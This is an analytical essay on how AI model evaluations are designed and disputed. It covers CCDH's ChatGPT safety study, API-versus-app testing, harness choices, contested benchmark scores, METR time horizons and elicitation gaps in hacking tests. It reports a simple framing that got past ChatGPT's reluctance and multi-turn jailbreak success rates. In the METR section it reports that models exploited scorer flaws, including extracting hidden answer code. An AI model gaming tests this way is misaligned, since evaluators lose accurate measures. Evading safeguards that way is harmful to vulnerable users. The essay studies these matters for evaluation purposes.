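OpenAI told The Guardian that the study "does not reflect the latest improvements made to ChatGPT in early October". It listed an updated GPT-5 model that better detected signs of distress, automatic routing to safer models, and parental controls. It also said CCDH had reached GPT-5 through the API rather than the chatbot, which supposedly has more guardrails.

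Before asking whether CCDH tested the right system, one should ask whether it found a difference at all. Under a standard test for two separate samples, with *p* as the combined share of harmful answers (115 of 240),

z = (63/120 − 52/120) / √(p(1 − p)(1/120 + 1/120)) = 0.092 / 0.064 ≈ 1.42

If the two models were equally likely to give harmful answers, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a harmful-answer rate about 3 points higher for GPT-4o to one about 22 points higher for GPT-5. The result suggests that GPT-5 gives harmful answers more often, but it doesn't meet the usual standard for statistical significance. CCDH would have needed about 460 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

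This calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both models received the same prompts, as Landymore's examples suggest, a paired test is better. It uses only the prompts on which the models got different verdicts and checks whether those split evenly between the two models. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which only GPT-5 was harmful and *c* the number on which only GPT-4o was. The totals fix *b* − *c* at 11, but *b* + *c* could be anywhere from 11 to 115, and the test's result depends on that sum.

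| Only GPT-5 harmful (b) | Only GPT-4o harmful (c) | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 18 | 7 | 4% |
| 21 | 10 | 7% |
| 36 | 25 | 20% |

The gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the models' verdicts differed on 25 prompts or fewer. If the verdicts were unrelated, they would be expected to differ on about 60, as in the bottom row. Settling the question therefore requires both verdicts for each of the 120 prompts. Several answers per prompt would also help.

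CCDH had collected repeated answers two months earlier, for *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025). Researchers posing as three 13-year-olds put 60 prompts to ChatGPT in the app, then repeated each one 20 times through the API. They judged 53% of the 1,200 API answers harmful. CCDH describes that study as a test of ChatGPT-4o, so GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers was 53% in August and 43% in October. The prompts, the model version or the rating may have changed between the two tests. The gap between these two results is about as large as the October gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

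CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers and GPT-4o in 9%, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. It reflects the models' style as well as their safety, because an offer of further help can lead towards danger or away from it.

OpenAI's point about the October update has some support, though only from its own tests. The addendum compares the versions of ChatGPT's default model from August 15 and October 3. On difficult prompts about self-harm instructions, the share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules fell from 19.5% to 11.0%. On prompts from users who might be experiencing psychosis, mania or isolated delusions, it fell from 72.7% to 7.4%. OpenAI chose prompts that its existing models handled badly, so these are not the rates in ordinary use.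 The update seems to have helped people who used ChatGPT after October 3, but the figures don't show that CCDH was wrong about the earlier version, which people had used for about two months. They also don't compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

The objection about the API is stronger than OpenAI's short statement suggested, because several models were called "GPT-5". In its system card for the launch, OpenAI lists a fast model, gpt-5-main, as the successor to GPT-4o, but says the API gives direct access to the slower "thinking" model. The API also offered a separate model, gpt-5-chat-latest, which was meant to match the fast one in ChatGPT. If CCDH asked the API simply for GPT-5, it probably compared GPT-4o with a model that most ChatGPT users did not get by default. The news reports on the study don't say which model name CCDH used.

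CCDH also tested the app itself. On September 16, its researchers opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held one conversation about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes answers much like those from the API, including fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets. The researchers sometimes got past the model's reluctance by adding "This is for a presentation". All four answers that CCDH reproduces end with an offer to do more, so the model invited further conversation in the app as well as through the API. The app's safeguards did not reliably stop such answers in September, but two conversations are too few to estimate a rate, and they took place before the October update.

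Part of the disagreement would remain even if both sides tested the same app. GPT-5 introduced "safe completions", which give as much help as OpenAI considers safe, where older models would refuse outright. In the September test, ChatGPT declined to write a realistic suicide note and offered a fictional, educational one instead. CCDH counted that as harmful, but OpenAI's graders, who apply the company's own rules, might well have passed it.

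According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), CCDH claimed that GPT-5 produces significantly more harmful responses than GPT-4o "when integrated into ChatGPT". OpenAI was right to reject this claim because CCDH had tested the API, and the results do not establish a significant difference even there. CCDH was right that GPT-5 often gave harmful answers to the kind of prompts it tested, and OpenAI's reply did not contradict that. OpenAI could have settled much of the matter by running CCDH's 120 prompts through ChatGPT and publishing the answers.

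### Is the app safer than the API?

In its reply, OpenAI assumes that ChatGPT's extra safeguards make it safer than the API. Three groups of researchers have since compared apps with APIs directly and found that the apps are only sometimes safer.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how ChatGPT responds to people who are losing touch with reality. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas in 20-turn conversations across 14 scenarios. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the app, copying the messages into the app by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help.

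GPT-4o behaved much better in the app than through the API. It showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 was slightly worse in the app, with more harmful and less helpful behaviour. OpenAI provides the two API models tested here specifically so that researchers can evaluate ChatGPT's behaviour, so a careless choice of model is unlikely to explain the gaps. With only 14 conversations per condition and moderate agreement between the graders, the small difference for GPT-5 is less certain than the large one for GPT-4o.

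The same experiment's results for the two models differ from CCDH's. In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. GPT-5 was still far from safe by this measure, averaging nearly one instance of flattery per turn. Both studies may be correct, because they measured different things. A model can be better at handling delusions over a long conversation but worse at refusing a single request about self-harm.

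In an audit published in June 2026, Steel and colleagues tested deliberate attempts to get harmful content. An AI attacker began each conversation with an innocent topic and worked towards a harmful request, in English or French. Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 38% in the app. For Gemini, the rates were 62% and 67%. With at most 60 attacks on each system, Gemini's five-point gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that its app added protection. Attacks on Claude Haiku succeeded 2% of the time through the API. Meta AI had no public API, and attacks on its app succeeded 5% of the time because a classifier blocked most of them before the model could answer.

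The result for ChatGPT supports OpenAI's objection less clearly than it seems to, because the app was not running the model that the researchers had tested through the API. It mostly served a smaller one, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes a larger one, GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the app's safeguards or the change of model caused the difference. This matters for judging whether the safeguards work, but not for a claim about users' safety, since users get whatever the app serves.

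On ordinary benchmarks, models tend to score slightly worse through the app than through the API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API, within seconds of each other, and repeated each question five times. Across nine benchmarks of general ability, social bias, sycophancy and factual knowledge, API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The largest gap was in sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API.

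The route can also change which model looks better. On BBQ, the test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost to it in the app, 90.8% to 93.9%. This is especially a problem for comparisons like CCDH's, because even if the app made both models safer, it might help one more than the other, so the API ranking might not hold in the app.

None of these studies repeats CCDH's test, and Wang and colleagues did not test refusals of dangerous requests. Together, the studies suggest that an evaluator who has tested only the API cannot assume that the app is safer by a fixed amount, or even that it is safer.

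### Which claims the objection defeats

The objection is valid against an evaluator who tests the API and then makes a claim about ordinary app users. A distressed teenager using ChatGPT does not choose a system prompt or a model name, so an evaluator has to measure the rate of harmful answers for such a user in the app, preferably from an account with a teenager's age. Regulators of consumer products also need app tests. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would put safety duties on consumer chatbot services, and an API test would not show whether a company had met them.

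The extra work of testing through the app only partly justifies leaving it out. Software cannot easily send thousands of prompts through an app, but Kirgis and colleagues completed 560 turns in the app by hand, and CCDH's comparison needed 240.

The objection doesn't apply to a claim about businesses that build on the API, because they don't get ChatGPT's parental controls or its routing to safer models unless they build something similar. Teenagers can be harmed here too, because many companion bots and other small apps run on these APIs. Steel and colleagues call the API's safety the floor that all such apps inherit. That is a useful approximation, but an app can be less safe than the bare API if its builder writes a system prompt that encourages compliance or uses a harness that hides the harmful purpose of a request. A careful builder can also do much better than the bare API, as GPT-5's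 jump from 11 to 57 with a basic prompt suggests. An evaluator who wants to inform businesses should therefore test the model both without a system prompt and with several plausible ones.

The objection also fails against claims about misusers who can choose between the app and the API. Someone who wants harmful content from ChatGPT and can pay for API access will use whichever refuses less, which in the Canadian audit was the API. The higher of the two success rates is therefore the relevant one for that person, and a safer app does not lower it. But a misuser who has only the app still faces the app's safeguards.

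A misuser can run an open-weight model without the developer's app, so the app hardly matters. For *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League tested several open models as malicious actors might, asking for antisemitic material such as arguments that the Holocaust did not happen. A developer could not dismiss such results by pointing to the filters in its own chatbot.

Testing the product does not always favour the developer. According to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025), psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK examined the free version of ChatGPT-5. OpenAI therefore could not object that they had tested the API instead of the product. They found that it still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice to people with mental illness.

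### Product tests are hard to repeat

Evaluators can't easily test both the API and the app, because an outsider cannot see or hold constant most of what an app does. The developer can change the system prompt, the filters or the model without telling anyone or changing the name on the screen. OpenAI's router, which moves sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, is an important safeguard for the users CCDH was worried about, but Kirgis and colleagues found no way to test it with software at scale.

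An evaluator might try to reproduce the app through the API. Wang and colleagues tried this with published system prompts that other people had extracted from the apps. The prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but hardly changed the accuracy gap between the API and the app, which went from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average.) Changing the temperature or top-p had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of the eight experiments. The published prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, but an outsider who follows every setting the developer exposes may still not reproduce the app.

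Answers also vary more in the app than through the API. When Wang and colleagues asked the same question twice, the two answers were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the app. For GPT-5.4 Thinking on one test of common-sense reasoning, the app was 18 points less consistent. A product test therefore needs more repetitions than an API test, and they are harder to collect. To avoid overloading the services, the team limited itself to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, the 60,112 answers in Gringras's experiment on harnesses would have taken about 50 days to collect. Developers' terms of service may also forbid automated use of their apps, which could deter other researchers from checking the results.

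The choice of account may also affect the results. Researchers usually open new accounts and switch off memory so that one conversation doesn't affect the next. But real users have histories, and the app may answer them differently. States United tried to allow for this in *AI and Elections* by asking Google's AI voters' questions both in a private browsing session and from an account with a history of reading election-sceptical material. No single account represents every user, so an evaluator has to decide whose experience to test.

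API tests have a milder form of the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for gpt-5-chat-latest with those of an earlier project that had used the same 14 scenarios in August. The model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, which may explain the change. A name that ends in "latest" refers to whatever version is current. Some API models also have a dated name, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, and using it makes it much more likely that someone else can repeat the test.

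Apps rarely offer a dated version, so a product test is a record of what the app did for certain accounts on certain days. The developer may reply that the product has since improved, and this may be true, as OpenAI's figures suggest it was in October 2025. But outsiders can no longer run the old app to measure the improvement. They have to rely on the developer, which can still run both versions, or on transcripts they saved at the time.

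## When models are compared, should each run at its own best settings?

Moving a test from the API to the app, or to another harness, can change which of two models scores higher. Anyone who ranks models therefore has to choose between two designs. In a fixed comparison, every model gets the same tasks, harness, budget and scoring rule. In a tuned comparison, each model gets the harness, prompts and effort level that suit it best.

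The two designs can produce opposite rankings. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks in two harnesses. Harness X is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Harness Y makes the model compare several possible actions before each step.

| | Solved in harness X | Solved in harness Y | Solved in the model's better harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 55 | 62 |
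| Model B | 54 | 68 | 68 |

Model A ranks first by eight tasks if both models run in harness X, but B ranks first by six if each runs in its better harness. If harness Y uses five times as many tokens per attempt as X, B costs 7.4 units per solved task, compared with 1.6 for A in harness X, so a customer on a tight budget might still prefer A.

A fixed comparison isolates the model's effect only in the harness the tester picked, since B would also win if both models used harness Y. OpenAI suggests its own Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents, but a harness that a developer built around its own models may not suit rival models equally well.

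Tuning has a different weakness. It rewards whoever tries the most setups. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks in any harness, and its developer tries ten harnesses and reports the best score. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer would report about 67.5% even though no harness helped. A tester can avoid this by choosing the harness using one set of tasks and scoring the model on another.

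Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, but it recommends using leading products, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to find out how much the best systems can do. OpenAI considers it ideal but impractical to build a harness for each task and system. If evaluators give models different optimised setups, OpenAI asks them to label the result a comparison of systems.

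### Disputed scores for o3, Grok 3 and Llama 4

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and the model's score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that every model then available scored under 2%, while o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%.

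According to Dataconomy, Epoch AI pointed out that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's. The model OpenAI released also differed from the one it had announced. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed, cost and everyday usefulness. Epoch AI also used an updated set of problems, and its harness may have been weaker. With so many differences, an outsider cannot tell how much of the 15-point gap came from each.

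The two organisations had already reported different scores for a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of over 32%, for the model at high effort with a Python tool, with the 11% that Epoch AI got in its own harness. Epoch AI offered the same possible explanations (harness, compute and problem set) and said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

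OpenAI's relationship to the benchmark made people more suspicious. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had not trained on the problems but could not vouch for the score until Epoch AI had run its own test. Training on the problems would have raised the score on that test too, so the test could not fully settle whether OpenAI had done so, and the 50 withheld problems are better evidence.

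OpenAI's 25% was a reasonable measure of how well its best internal system could do, but a poor guide to what customers would get in April. It was also a weak basis for comparison with the rivals' 2%, because Chen described aggressive settings only for o3.

The dispute over Grok 3, which xAI launched in February 2025, was about how many times each model attempted a question. xAI published a chart in which Grok 3 outscored OpenAI's o3-mini on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Grok 3's top score used majority voting, in which the model answered each question 64 times and its most common answer counted. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out o3-mini's score with the same voting. On single attempts, o3-mini at high effort outscored Grok 3. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with each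 other.

Voting can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model only ever gives one of two answers to a question. If it is right 60% of the time on a single try, the majority answer from 64 tries will be right about 93% of the time, but if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer will be right about 4% of the time. Voting helps most when a model is right more often than not but unreliable. xAI was entitled to report the voted score, and it disclosed the method. But the chart compared 64 attempts by one model with a single attempt by another, so it did not show which model was better under either design.

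Meta's tuning went further, because it changed the model itself. In April 2025 the company entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer, and it reached second place. Meta's announcement called it an experimental chat version. The Maverick that Meta released for download was a different model, and it ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. A customer could have copied xAI's voting by paying for 64 answers, but no settings would have turned the downloadable Maverick into the version that came second.

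### Do developers usually inflate their scores?

These cases attracted attention because the scores did not match, so they are weak evidence of how often mismatches occur. Epoch AI checked more systematically. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, with the score Epoch AI measured itself.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error |
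|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by its standard error. No result was larger than 1, and a result had to exceed 1.96 to be significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, which could easily be chance.

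The check rules out only large exaggerations, because for a single model it could not detect gaps smaller than about four to six points. GPQA-Diamond is also easy to reproduce, since the model answers multiple-choice questions without tools and there is little to tune. Meta's and xAI's models both pass this check, which suggests that a developer's scores can be accurate on a simple test but misleading on tests where extra attempts or a special version of the model make a difference.

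### METR's time horizons

METR's measure of progress comes closer to a fixed comparison. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

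p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is 50%. The chance is an average over tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

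METR gives all models the same tasks and scoring method, but it chooses a harness for each new model by trying the model on a small set of development tasks. Its two usual harnesses are ReAct, a simple loop, and Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest and rate possible actions before each step. METR then runs the model on a larger, separate set of tasks, which protects the scores from the selection effect described above.

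METR retests models when it changes the tasks or the software that runs them. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from UK AISI, expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and OpenAI's o3's from 94 to 121. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times as long as o3's in the old suite and 1.8 times as long in the new one. Comparing GPT-5's new estimate with o3's old one would have given a ratio of 2.3.

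Most of these changes came from the tasks and from chance. To isolate the effect of the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks. GPT-4o and o3 solved significantly more tasks under the old framework, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 under Inspect. On the new tasks, o3's horizons in the two frameworks were almost the same, at 116 and 119 minutes.

A February 2026 comparison by METR does not support critics who think its harnesses hold models back. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR does not test Claude Code or Codex, although much of the practical improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from such harnesses, but METR had tested both. METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex, then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead.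 Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours METR's harness but is not statistically significant.

One possible reason is that people usually work alongside these products. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR also tested whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but quadrupling the budget to 32 million barely changed the horizon. The harness comparison covers only two models, and METR used GPT-5 instead of the version that OpenAI trained for Codex. It is good evidence that the lack of a commercial harness did not make METR's horizons for these two models far too low. It doesn't show that harnesses made no difference to programmers, who can correct an agent as it works.

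METR's preliminary runs also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, as in the example of models A and B. Requiring one harness for both would probably have favoured one of them.

### Successes that exploit the scorer

A shared scoring rule can affect models very differently if some of them cheat more. According to OpenAI, METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first implied a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had gained some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the task, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, before METR corrected its calculations. GPT-5.4 therefore looks slightly better than Opus 4.5 if successes gained by cheating are excluded, and more than twice as good if they are counted.

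The problem was worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
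| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model.

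METR's standard rule is the most sensible for a ranking, because it credits every model only with legitimate work. But METR believes that the harness's prompts and task wording also influence how often a model cheats, so a fixed harness may cause more cheating in one model than in another. A fair ranking therefore needs the cheating rate next to each score, and preferably a second run with the loopholes closed.

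The estimates were also unstable because only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

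### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combined the two designs when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI (2026) followed DeepSeek's recommendations for the system prompt, temperature, top-p, context length and output length, and ran the model at maximum reasoning effort. It also ran the American models at their highest effort levels. But for tasks that required an agent, it put every model in the same ReAct harness with the same token budget.

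CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and performed much like GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The table gives CAISI's scores for V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the evaluation.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
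| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
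| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and scored one point lower on GPQA-Diamond. It scored far lower on hacking, PortBench and abstract puzzles, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which tests to count. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard against picking the ones that make a Chinese model look weak.

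The size of the gap between models also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI estimated each model's overall ability from its chance of solving tasks of different difficulty, and gave equal weight to five domains: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The single hacking benchmark therefore counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 4.8 points in a plain average of the nine scores, and by 7.7 points if each domain counts equally.

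The objection about hosting is the easiest for CAISI to answer. Outside hosts often run open-weight models badly, but CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud chips it controlled and checked for mistakes by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score. The matching score makes a serious general fault unlikely. It is weaker evidence about long agent sessions, because GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions might not reveal a fault in how the model calls tools or handles a long history.

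The harness and budget are more open to doubt. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget. Its budget was 500,000 weighted tokens for that test, and one million for PortBench and the hacking challenges. A low budget or a plain harness could change the ranking if it held back some models more than others. The harness may do this, since Epoch AI's tests on SWE-bench Verified found that the choice of harness had a larger effect on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking than on GPT-5. CAISI also had to estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

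These doubts don't justify dismissing the whole gap. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on the abstract puzzles, and nothing in CAISI's description of its agent setup suggests that the harness caused this. The eight-month figure is less certain because it depends on the weights and the agent tests.

CAISI's conclusion about DeepSeek's costs has also changed. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In the 2026 evaluation, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that CAISI judged most comparable. CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so neither model could appear cheaper by failing tasks at low cost.

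A different choice of tests can make the gap between American and Chinese models look much smaller. In October 2026 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3%, down from about 9% in May, according to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure comes from LiveBench, a general benchmark on which DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. If those scores are treated as success rates, the Anthropic model's odds of solving a task were about 1.2 times DeepSeek's. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's. DeepSeek's progress between the two models may explain part of the difference, but the tests also differ. Running V4.1 Flash on CAISI's tasks would show how much each factor contributes.

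## How far can a test understate what a model can do?

An evaluator who only wants to rank models can tolerate a plain harness or a small budget, as long as it holds every model back by about the same amount. An evaluator who wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous has a harder job, because people who use the model later may have a better setup. The elicitation-gap argument has four steps:

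1. A score shows what a model did in the evaluator's setup, so the model can do at least that much.
2. A better setup can raise the score substantially.
3. Some later user may have a better setup than the evaluator had.
4. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator drew out at least as much as any later user could, or left a safety margin to cover the difference.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, accept this reasoning and treat a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The gap between that bound and the model's actual capability has to be measured, and it varies with the model, the task and what the evaluator left out. The best evidence comes from hacking, where software can check automatically whether an attack worked.

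### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark in which some tasks require a model to find a memory flaw in a short program and write an input that triggers it. No model did well, and Meta concluded that language models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with only the answer, so it could not write out its reasoning, run the program or revise an answer that was almost right.

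They ran the tasks again in Naptime, a harness with a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a tool that checks whether the model's input worked. Each model got up to 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the "buffer overflow" tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tasks.

These headline gains combine several changes. The figures for GPT-4 Turbo help to separate them.

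| | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tasks, the tools accounted for most of the gain. On the memory corruption tasks, tools alone or extra attempts alone added little, but the two together more than doubled the score. Part of that gain was spurious, because the model could crash some programs in an easy, unintended way. After Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, the tools raised the 20-attempt score from 0.32 to 0.55. All the memory corruption figures in the table also use a more sensitive crash detector, which had already raised the single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32.

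The original buffer overflow prompt did not mention that the model had to exploit a flaw. Adding a sentence to say so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's 20-attempt score in Naptime from 0.26 to 0.72. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, gained almost nothing from the tools, scoring 0.19 without them and 0.21 with them. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use such an environment. If so, an evaluator who found a small gap for last year's model cannot assume that the gap will be small for this year's model.

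In Naptime, Glazunov and Brand agreed with Meta that models needed substantial progress before they would affect the daily work of security researchers. But they objected that Meta's test could not support this conclusion, because the test might have missed a breakthrough if one had happened.

### Larger budgets

The models in the Naptime study are long out of date, but the UK AI Security Institute has found that tests can also greatly understate what recent models can do. In one of its "cyber ranges", or simulated networks, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to OpenAI, raising the token budget in the institute's range tests from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

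UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the same pattern in Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* is a broader study. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on part of its private hacking tests, and Irregular, a security company, allowed 1,000 turns on part of its own. Both budgets were far larger than usual. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less. On about 8% of the institute's tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

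Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. If *S*(*B*) is the success rate with budget *B*, this means

S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + c × log₂(B / B₀)

where *c* is the gain per doubling. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling, so a test with 100 million tokens would be expected to find a success rate of about 35%. The formula cannot hold forever, because no success rate exceeds 100%, but within its range it lets an evaluator estimate how much a budget cap is hiding.

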